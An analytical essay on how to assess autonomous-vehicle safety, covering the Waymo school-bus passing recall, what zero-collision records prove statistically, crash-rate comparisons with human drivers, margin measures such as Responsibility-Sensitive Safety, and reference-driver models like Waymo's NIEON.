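The argument for an outcome test starts from the premise that societies regulate driving mainly to prevent harm. That premise is hard to dispute, although traffic laws also keep traffic moving and govern how people share the road.

The argument also assumes that rules matter only for preventing harm. It implies that a policy's infractions would not matter if it ignored stop signs but still crashed less than anyone else. This premise is weaker because other people rely on the rules. A child who sees a school bus's stop sign extended may cross without checking every car. A car that ignores the sign makes that reliance unsafe, even if its sensors would usually detect the child in time, and the danger may not show up in its crash record for years.

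Supporters of defining adverse behaviour by its outcomes can also argue that harm is easier to verify than an infraction. An injury or a deployed airbag leaves evidence, whereas whether a driver broke a rule can depend on how the rule is worded. This is true of serious crashes, but less so of minor ones, which people often do not report.

These premises make a good case for using outcomes to compare whole fleets. They make a weaker case for judging a particular behaviour by its outcome, because harm is rare, depends partly on luck, and can't be prevented once it has happened.

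If two cars with identical software run the same red light at the same speed, and a cyclist happens to be crossing in front of only one of them, an outcome test fails that car and passes the other, although both cars did the same thing. Philosophers call this problem moral luck. In Thomas Nagel's example, a lorry driver who has neglected his brakes kills a child who runs into the road, and people blame him far more than an equally negligent driver who never meets a child. British law takes both conduct and outcome into account. Dangerous driving is an offence whether or not anyone is hurt, but causing death by dangerous driving carries a much heavier maximum sentence.

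Luck affects the outcome test less for a fleet than for one driver, because the same software may repeat a behaviour thousands of times. If a behaviour has a 1% chance of causing a collision, 1,000 repetitions will produce about ten collisions. However, the test can identify the behaviour as unsafe only after collisions have happened.

Serious harm is also too rare to be a quick measure of safety. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the fatal crash rate for human drivers in the United States at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove two million miles a week and was as safe as human drivers would have a fatal crash about once every 40 weeks. Its developers may replace the software several times in that period, so they would learn little about any one version from fatal crashes.

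Developers can avoid some of the delay by counting collisions in simulation, where they hurt nobody, provided the simulated traffic is realistic. They can also treat minor collisions as an early warning of fatal ones, but this works only if both have similar causes. A policy that clips kerbs while parking, for example, may still detect pedestrians reliably.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's school bus violations are a large real-world example of infractions without harm. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding stop sign on the left side, is extended.

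On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side. It passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

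Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, widely deployed by mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were in its way, and drove on to make room while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

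The software applied two rules, one to stay still for a school bus and one to avoid impeding it. The rules usually did not conflict, because a bus that is letting children off is not about to leave. The error began when the software predicted that the bus was about to leave, but this prediction could make the car move only because the software prioritized clearing the way over staying still. Waymo changed that priority, so the updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining stationary for a school bus.

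The first event that Waymo later traced to this fault also took place on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring. In October its engineers investigated a rise in cars passing school buses this way and identified the cause. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release, and began analysing the comparative risk of the behaviour. The correction reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

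On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided to formally recall 3,067 vehicles. The filing doesn't state how often human drivers do this. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour, all from between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions.

A test based only on outcomes would not have led to Waymo's recall over vehicles driving past stopped school buses. Waymo acknowledged in the filing that passing a stopped bus may carry a higher collision risk than staying still. It added that the sensors for detecting and avoiding pedestrians and other vulnerable road users "remained fully functional" during the passings.

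A human driver who passes a school bus may not have noticed it, and might not notice a child either. The Waymo cars had detected the bus and could still brake for a child they detected, which is a reason to expect fewer collisions per passing than with inattentive human drivers. Collisions could still happen, because a bus hides part of the road from even a perfect sensor and a car needs some distance to stop. Requiring traffic to wait protects children whom drivers and sensors have not yet detected.

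GovTech quotes a letter in which the Austin school district described a Waymo car passing a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road". A record of outcomes would not show whether the car tracked the student throughout and kept clear, or whether the student was simply walking out of its path.

### Passings after the fix

The Austin letter listed 19 illegal passings. Topka (2025), director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about them on 24 November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. She asked whether the company would stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reported that Waymo would not suspend service and believed a software update had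 made its cars better than human drivers at handling these situations. The district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update.

The passings continued into January 2026. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, the later one involving a bus on a special-needs route. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether a manufacturer's remedy worked, and opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

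Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" but marks the total as confidential. Waymo responded that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

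Most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if it worked, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 20 passings in the eight weeks between the first known event and the completed fix, and 30 in the next 35 school weeks. Then 60% of the passings came after the fix, yet the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to about 0.9. The fleet was also growing. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total as 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, and Waymo gives 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The increase averages nearly four million miles a week, about twice the rate of the previous October. Without NHTSA's confidential total, outsiders cannot tell whether the actual rate of passings fell.

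The later passings may also have other causes. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that in one Austin case, the car drove past the bus after receiving help from a human operator in Michigan. Under a rule test, each of these passings is still an infraction, regardless of how the rate changed.

### What "no collisions" proves

The lack of collisions is evidence about the danger of passing a school bus, and a simple probability calculation shows how strong that evidence is. Austin documented 19 passings, rounded here to 20. If each passing independently has the same chance p of causing a collision, the chance of no collisions in 20 passings is (1 − p)²⁰.

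If p were 1%, the fleet would have an 82% chance of a clean record, because 0.99²⁰ is about 0.82. A clean record is therefore what one would expect even from a behaviour that hits someone once in every hundred passings. To find the highest risk that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

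p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Twenty passings without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 14% per passing. The real risk was probably far lower, but 20 passings are too few to show this on their own.

| Passings without a collision | Highest compatible chance of a collision per passing |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a fleet passes many stopped school buses without hitting anyone, the upper limit on the risk per passing is roughly 3 divided by the number of passings. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would therefore take about 3,000 passings with no one hit, and no regulator could reasonably allow that.

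The calculation's assumptions favour Waymo in one respect. The passings may have closely resembled one another, because the cars ran similar software and 19 of the 20 passings took place in a single school district. Twenty passings at one quiet stop would be weak evidence about a busy one. Many of the passings also probably took place with no child near the car's path. If a child was close in only three of the 20, only those three are evidence about that more dangerous situation, and the upper limit for it rises to 63%.

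Unreported passings would instead lower the limit. A collision with a child would almost certainly become known, but a passing might not if no camera recorded it, so there were probably more passings without a collision than were documented.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week. That figure is some evidence that the cars rarely pass stopped school buses, but it does not show that passing them is safe. In most of those encounters, the car presumably stayed stopped behind the bus, where it was in little danger of hitting a child.

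The same calculation applies to fatal crashes. If the human rate is 1.25 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the middle of the range in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without one to show at 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Less severe outcomes are common enough to measure. The largest recent comparison is Waymo's own analysis of its 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. The human benchmarks come from police crash records and mileage data for the places where Waymo operates. Waymo adjusted them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

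| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being compared | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

The serious-injury result implies that Waymo had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three could be partly due to luck, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, is 85% below the benchmark. Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear injury crashes, at 48%. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against an expected 13, which is not a statistically significant difference.

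Waymo has a stake in these results, and it chose which outcomes to measure and how. The Autopian pointed out that Waymo's own researchers produced an earlier version, which covered 56.7 million miles. But the crash reports are public, and Waymo lists which ones it put in each category so that others can repeat the count.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2026 analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, which found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas and years. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human-driven cars. The reductions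 were still 86% and 90% when the comparison included only newer human-driven cars with modern driver-assistance features, so Waymo's advantage does not come merely from comparing new cars with old ones.

The size of Waymo's advantage is less certain than its direction. Waymo raised the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The benchmarks also exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, so the results may not hold for other kinds of road.

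A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers injury figures without any improvement in driving. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving automated vehicles and 66% of those involving human-driven ones. When Jang counted only automated vehicles with passengers, their rate rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the original gap. Empty cars cannot explain the large fall in pedestrian injuries, because pedestrians are outside the car.

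Jang also found that, in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This suggests that in many of the remaining crashes, harm occurred without the automated vehicle committing an infraction. Jang found no sign in the data that the automated vehicles contributed to such crashes by braking abruptly, which would have made the result less favourable.

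### Why a low crash rate does not settle the matter

A crash rate averages over everything a fleet does, so it can hide a dangerous behaviour that occurs rarely. The faulty school-bus release was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which Waymo's cars drove roughly 18 million miles. At the rates in Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have had about 68 injury crashes over that distance, and Waymo about 12. If the fault had caused five more crashes, each injuring a child, Waymo's total would have risen to 17, still 75% below the human benchmark.

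The average also combines many versions of the software. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, before the August release introduced the behaviour. Those miles were good evidence about the earlier versions, but not about the fault introduced in August.

Crash rates are more useful for deciding whether the cars should be on the road at all. In Austin, Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.25 for human drivers. If the company had suspended service at school times, as the district asked, some passengers would have travelled in human-driven cars instead, and injuries might have increased. This was a reasonable argument against suspension, though it would be stronger with crash rates for those hours and streets.

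Waymo's low crash rate did not justify letting its cars pass school buses, because the company could correct the fault and keep the low rate. The relevant comparison was between passing the bus and waiting behind it. Waiting usually takes a minute or two, while passing puts a child at some risk, which cannot be estimated from 20 uneventful cases.

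## Unsafe states, in which too little margin is left to avoid a crash

Under a margin test, a car passing a stopped school bus fails if it could not have avoided a child stepping out from behind the bus at a foreseeable speed, whether or not a child was there. An outcome test would count this as a failure only if the car hit someone. A car can fail a margin test while obeying every traffic rule, for instance by passing a row of parked vans at a legal speed that is too fast to stop in time if someone stepped out.

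To apply the test, engineers need to express the margin as a number. They call such numbers surrogate safety measures because they use near misses in place of crashes, which are too rare to provide enough data quickly.

### Time to collision and its blind spot

One of the most widely used measures is time to collision, which *HERMES* (2026), a study of traffic conflicts at signalled junctions, traces back to 1972. It is the time left before two road users meet if both keep their present path and speed. For one car behind another:

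time to collision = gap ÷ (speed of rear car − speed of front car)

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind one travelling at 15 m/s, has a time to collision of 30 ÷ 5 = 6 seconds. A tester has to choose a threshold below which this time counts as too short. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios, uses 0.5 seconds for unsafe events and 1.0 second for near misses. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) reports no consensus on the danger of values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, and notes that many events below 1.5 seconds end safely.

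Time to collision can miss the danger when one car follows another too closely at the same speed. If two cars travel at 20 m/s with 5 m between them, the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is infinite, the same as on an empty road. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car brakes just as hard half a second later, the gap is 4 m and the closing speed is 4 m/s when the rear car starts braking, so the cars collide one second after that. With that response time, the rear car could not have avoided the crash by braking once the front car began to slow, even though the time to collision was still infinite at that moment.

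Another common measure, the deceleration rate to avoid a crash, is the gentlest braking that would prevent a collision. In the example with a 30 m gap, it is 5² ÷ (2 × 30), or about 0.4 m/s². It has the same blind spot, because it is zero when the speeds are equal. Post-encroachment time, also common, is the interval between one road user leaving a point and another arriving there. If a pedestrian steps out of a car's path and the car reaches that spot 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. It would measure how closely Sisask and colleagues' self-taught policy passed behind pedestrians on the crosswalk, but only after each pass was over.

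### A distance that allows for sudden braking

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) removes the blind spot by assuming that the front car may brake at any moment. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed RSS. It is meant to be a mathematical version of the duty of care, the principle in civil law that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

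The formula for following another car starts from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that moment, then brakes less sharply than the front car. The smallest safe gap is the one that still lets the rear car stop without touching:

d = max( 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ (2 b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_f) )

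- d is the minimum gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- b_r is the least braking the rear car will apply once it responds.
- b_f is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance, because the front car keeps moving while it brakes. The "max" keeps the distance from being negative.

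Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car will brake at 4 m/s², the required gap is:

10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 m

If it will brake at 6 m/s², the third term shrinks:

10 + 0.4 + 38.5 − 25 ≈ 24 m

A car following at 30 m is therefore unsafe under one assumption and safe under the other, even though every position and speed is the same. The assumption is partly about comfort, since *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the model's logic, describes b_r as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. A developer can shorten the required gap by committing the car to brake harder in an emergency, but this is less comfortable for its passengers.

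### Proper response and responsibility

Two cars driving side by side on a motorway are much too close lengthwise, but they are in no danger unless one drifts. RSS therefore has a second formula, for sideways distance, and defines a situation as dangerous only when both distances are too small.

The "proper response" required of each driver then depends on which distance became too small last. If a car has closed up on the one ahead in its own lane, it may not accelerate at more than *a* during the response time, and after that it must brake by at least *b_r* until the gap is safe again. If a car has drifted towards another in the next lane, it must stop moving sideways. The other car must not move towards it, but does not have to brake at first. If the drifting car fails to respond, the other must take evasive action if it can do so without endangering anyone else.

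Under RSS, an agent is responsible for an accident if it did not make the proper response, so being in danger does not by itself count as bad behaviour. If another car cuts in 10 m ahead of an autonomous vehicle, the vehicle has done nothing wrong yet, and the situation should count against its policy only if the policy fails to make the proper response. A measure such as time to collision, used alone, would be equally low whoever caused the danger.

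A car can also be responsible in this sense without breaking the rules. Suppose a car has a green light, but another is stuck in the middle of the junction. Under RSS, the approaching car must brake if it has room to stop, because right of way is "given, not taken". If it drives on and hits the stranded car, it is responsible.

The same method covers pedestrians, with different numbers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian standing in a residential street and assume a half-second delay, with acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². The pedestrian could then move 50 cm before stopping, so an approaching car must always be able to stop at least that far away. For people hidden from view, the car is allowed to assume a limit on how fast they will emerge, which matters in cases like the child struck in Santa Monica.

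### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the parameters, since they determine what every driver may assume about the others. Each value is a compromise between safety and traffic flow. If the rear car had to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every moving car as stationary, and the 43 m gap would grow to 68 m. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) similarly argues that planning for a front car with the brakes of a race car would produce gaps that are safe but too long to be useful. Under a more moderate assumption, a car that keeps exactly to the formula can still hit one that brakes harder than expected.

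Published values vary. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a braking value chosen to match a German rule of thumb, under which the safe gap in metres is half the speed in kilometres per hour. Hasuo quotes a set of values from earlier research on human car-following. The table applies both sets, and the values from the two worked examples, to cars travelling at 20 m/s.

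| Assumptions | Response time | Rear car accelerates | Rear car brakes | Front car brakes | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, gentle braking | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| Values quoted by Hasuo | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34 m |
| Values matched to the German rule of thumb | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32 m |
| Worked example, harder braking | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m |

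Braking and acceleration limits change with the weather, the road surface and driving style, so fixed values may not suit every road. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, instead estimates these limits from the recorded movements of surrounding vehicles.

IEEE 2846, the main standard in this area, specifies which properties of other road users' movement a safety model must assume limits for, but leaves most of the numbers open. An overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) lists these properties for common driving situations. For a car following another road user, the model must assume a limit on how hard the one in front may brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the properties include walking speed, response time and how quickly the person may change direction. The limits must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible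 and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

Someone must still decide how rare a behaviour has to be before it is too rare to count under that definition. A literature review for the standard lists pedestrian speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crosswalk to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a person running across a junction, which is about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A car that allowed for the maximum speed everywhere could hardly drive in a town. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derives bounds more systematically for four situations, using recorded traffic and how often each behaviour occurred.

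In early 2022, IEEE found only two such numbers set by regulators. German rules let an automated car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping classes any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. Using the German figure in the second worked example would lengthen the required gap from 24 m to 29 m.

The IEEE working group has since added an amendment and a guide to choosing and validating the values. The group's page, *WG*, states that the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee that a system is safe overall.

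### The claim that no one need crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can occur if all road users make the proper response. For two cars in one lane, the proof starts with a safe gap between them. The cars cannot touch without first entering a dangerous situation, which begins when the gap shrinks to the minimum. The formula makes that minimum long enough for the rear car to stop. Either the gap recovers or the rear car stops, and the same argument applies when it next moves off.

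The proof extends to heavy traffic because a car can check each neighbour separately. A car is never required to speed up for one approaching from behind, so its duty to brake for the car ahead never conflicts with a duty to the car behind.

The guarantee holds only if front cars brake no harder than b_f, everyone responds within the assumed time, hidden road users keep to the assumed speeds, and each car locates the others correctly. If one driver breaks these conditions, the result no longer rules out a crash. It can still help to decide who is responsible, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that in one case even responsibility is unclear.

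Suppose car A follows car B at a safe distance, and B blocks A's view of a third car, C, which has stopped in the lane. B swerves around C at the last moment. A cannot stop in time, has no free lane to swerve into, and hits C. A was entitled to assume that B was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay ahead, so A is not responsible. B failed to respond properly to C, but B was not in the crash, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave open whether anyone can blame B.

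They could have closed this gap by requiring A to allow for a stationary car hidden by every vehicle it follows. At 30 m/s, with braking of 10 m/s², A would then need a following distance of 45 m, plus the distance it covers during its response time. They reject this because drivers on motorways commonly follow much more closely.

### Objections from real roads

If drivers commonly keep shorter gaps than the RSS formula requires, a test based on it will classify much ordinary driving as dangerous. The German rule-of-thumb study easily found pairs of cars closer together than the RSS distance in drone recordings of normal motorway traffic. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that recorded drivers broke Germany's safety-distance rule by around 10% on average.

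Common behaviour can still be unsafe. Drivers who follow closely usually avoid a crash because the car in front rarely brakes at 8 m/s², and the margin is there for when it does. It is harder to dismiss the practical problem that a car leaving 43 m in dense traffic encourages other drivers to move into the space, and must then drop back again. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later defence of RSS, argues that the rules must permit agile driving and not block traffic. Whether they do depends on the parameters. At 20 m/s, a gap of 24 m is 1.2 seconds of travel, which many drivers would accept, while 43 m is more than two seconds.

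Perception errors are another weakness, because the formula depends on accurate speeds and distances. If the rear car in the worked examples overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s, it will calculate a safe gap about 2.6 m too short. If it fails to detect the front car, it won't calculate one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing as a separate problem, to be solved with independent sensor systems and tested on recorded data. This separation helps an investigator, who can apply the formula to both the positions the car perceived and the true ones. If only the true positions show a dangerous gap, the planning was sound and the fault lies in perception.

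*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines physical variation and finds a special case that needs extra distance. The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less sharply than the front car. Suppose instead that an automated car follows a heavy lorry. The lorry travels at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The car travels at 24 m/s, holds that speed for half a second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The car would need 48 m to stop and the lorry 50 m, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But because the car starts faster, it would gain 7 m on the lorry before their speeds matched, and with a smaller gap it would hit the lorry while both were still moving.

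Critics also object that RSS relies on other people behaving well. Hasuo accepts that RSS will not end accidents, because human drivers will not always follow its rules. A boxed-in car can do nothing if the cars around it close in, and under RSS it would not be to blame. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into a formal logic of obligations and showed that it allows a car to facilitate an accident. The duty to take evasive action partly answers the objection, but it applies only once the situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond. A careful driver would often slow down earlier, when they saw that someone else was about to make a mistake.

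### How well margins predict crashes

Margin measures have had mixed results in recent tests. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,656 four-second scenes from DeepAccident, a simulated dataset in which some scenes end in a collision, and checked how often a scene with a collision received a worse score than a scene without one. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect measure 1.0. RSS got 0.529, barely better than chance. Post-encroachment time got 0.667, the best version of time to collision 0.685, and a new measure that combines a physical formula with machine learning 0.793.

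The new measure had an advantage, because Luo and colleagues trained it on other scenes from the same dataset. RSS also has a different purpose, which is to identify situations in which a crash would follow if someone braked hard, and in most of them nobody does. Among scenes without a collision, RSS correlated more strongly with the severity of the drivers' braking and swerving than any other measure they tried (0.36, against 0.28 for the new measure). A correlation of 0.36 is still weak, but it suggests that RSS contains some information about near misses that a record of collisions lacks.

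In the same study, retraining the new measure without information about near misses slightly raised its agreement with collisions, from 0.793 to 0.821, but lowered its correlation with evasive effort from 0.28 to 0.08. So a measure can become better at identifying crashes while becoming worse at ranking the driving that avoided them.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, used recordings of human drivers. Their main source was the 100-Car study, which followed 100 vehicles for a year and supplied 180 sequences with a crash or near-crash and 129 safe ones. They set each measure to catch at least 90% of the dangerous sequences and calculated how many of the safe ones triggered no false alarm. They then repeated the test on crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study.

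| Measure | Safe sequences without a false alarm, 100-Car | Same, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision, in two dimensions | 80.1% | 52.0% |
| Time advantage (predicted time between two road users at a shared point) | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Emergency index (how hard a driver must act to avoid a collision) | 83.9% | 45.0% |
| Spacing compared with what is usual in similar traffic | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| Score learned from crashes and near-crashes | 97.1% | 85.9% |

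On the second dataset, the three measures based on simple formulas raised false alarms in about half of the safe sequences. The learned score performed better and gave an average of 6.0 seconds' warning, compared with 1.8 seconds for time to collision. However, the safe sequences were fairly easy to recognise because Li and colleagues had excluded any with braking above 1.5 m/s². They also caution against treating unusual spacing as a sign of danger, since an arrangement of cars can be harmless or hazardous whether it is rare or common.

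Even a measure that ranks situations well does not give the probability of a crash. Some researchers estimate this probability with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict rare floods. They take the closest encounters in traffic data, fit a curve to them, and extend the curve to the point of contact. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that applied this method to recordings from automated vehicles on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

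The method can use thousands of near misses where crash records contain only a handful of collisions. It works only if the near misses and the crashes have similar causes, and the same is true of using minor collisions to warn of fatal ones.

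## Deviation from a reference driver

A car can keep every distance that a margin test requires and still drive in a way that a sensible person would not, for instance by passing a crowd of children on a kerb without slowing down. A reference-driver test can detect such driving by comparing it with what a suitable driver would have done.

The result depends on who the suitable driver is and when that driver takes over from the policy in the comparison. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist who swerves around a pothole. An alert human who took over at the moment of the swerve might also have hit the cyclist, but the same human taking over ten seconds earlier might have seen the pothole and left more room.

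### Average drivers and careful drivers

The average driver is the easiest reference to use, because crash statistics already describe whole populations. Waymo's comparison of its injury rate with a human benchmark uses this kind of reference. The average is a lenient standard, though, because a few very bad drivers can greatly increase the average crash rate. In a group of 100 drivers who all cover the same distance, for example, 90 might have one crash per million miles, while the other ten, who drink or text at the wheel, have 11. The average would then be two crashes per million miles. A fleet with a rate of 1.5 would be below that average but would still crash more often than 90 of the 100 drivers.

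In *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, Fitzgerald (2026) accepts that "safer than humans" is better than nothing but calls it "an unlivable standard". An average crash rate also doesn't show how fast a car should pass a particular school.

British law uses a stricter reference. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The wording is close to that of the careless-driving offence. A careful and competent driver is sober and attentive, and slows down where trouble is likely. No database records how often these drivers crash, because police reports do not record how careful a driver usually is.

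Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in a transport newsletter, compares this reference to the standard for professional drivers. People judge a bus driver who hits a pupil near a school more harshly than they would an ordinary motorist, because they expect a professional to know better. The comparison is natural because robotaxis also carry paying passengers.

### The driver models in UN Regulation 157

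UN Regulation 157 sets approval requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which work at Level 3. Nolte and colleagues report that, under the regulation, risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The European Union's rules for Level 4 vehicles use a very similar definition.

That definition concerns overall risk, so, like an average crash rate, it is of limited use for judging a single event. For single events, the regulation refers to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also allows for the fact that an automated system will prevent only some of the collisions that a competent human could not.

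Testers need a model of a competent human driver to tell which collisions are preventable, and Regulation 157 includes two such models. The Careful and Competent Driver Model came from Japan's association of car manufacturers. The Fuzzy Safety Model represents a driver who anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk.

*Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman compared two driver models, the Careful and Competent Driver Model and the Fuzzy Safety Model, with real drivers from the American SHRP2 study. The first model generally responded to hazards later than the real drivers, and the second responded earlier.

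The difference matters for approval. If another vehicle cuts in and the slower model cannot avoid hitting it, a tester using that model would class the crash as unpreventable, even if most of the drivers in SHRP2 would have braked in time. The model is named after the driver it is meant to represent, but its timing was worse than an ordinary driver's.

### How Waymo's NIEON model works

Waymo built its own reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a human who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger when it starts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how Waymo uses NIEON to test software before release.

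The method starts with a conflict that another road user causes, such as a driver running a red light. Analysts mark when the surprising event begins and when it ends, and the interval between the two is the ramp-up time. A car drifting slowly into the lane has a long ramp-up time, and a child darting out from behind a van has a short one. People respond faster when the ramp-up is shorter. Waymo's researchers fitted a straight line to data from human drivers who had their eyes on the road:

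response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

For example, with an intercept of 0.4 seconds and a slope of 0.5, the response time is 1.4 seconds for a drift that develops over 2 seconds and 0.5 seconds for a child who appears within 0.2 seconds.

The software then runs three simulations of what the model driver does after that delay. The driver only brakes in the first, swerves left in the second and swerves right in the third. Waymo keeps the best of the three outcomes, which favours the model driver because a real driver has to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would end.

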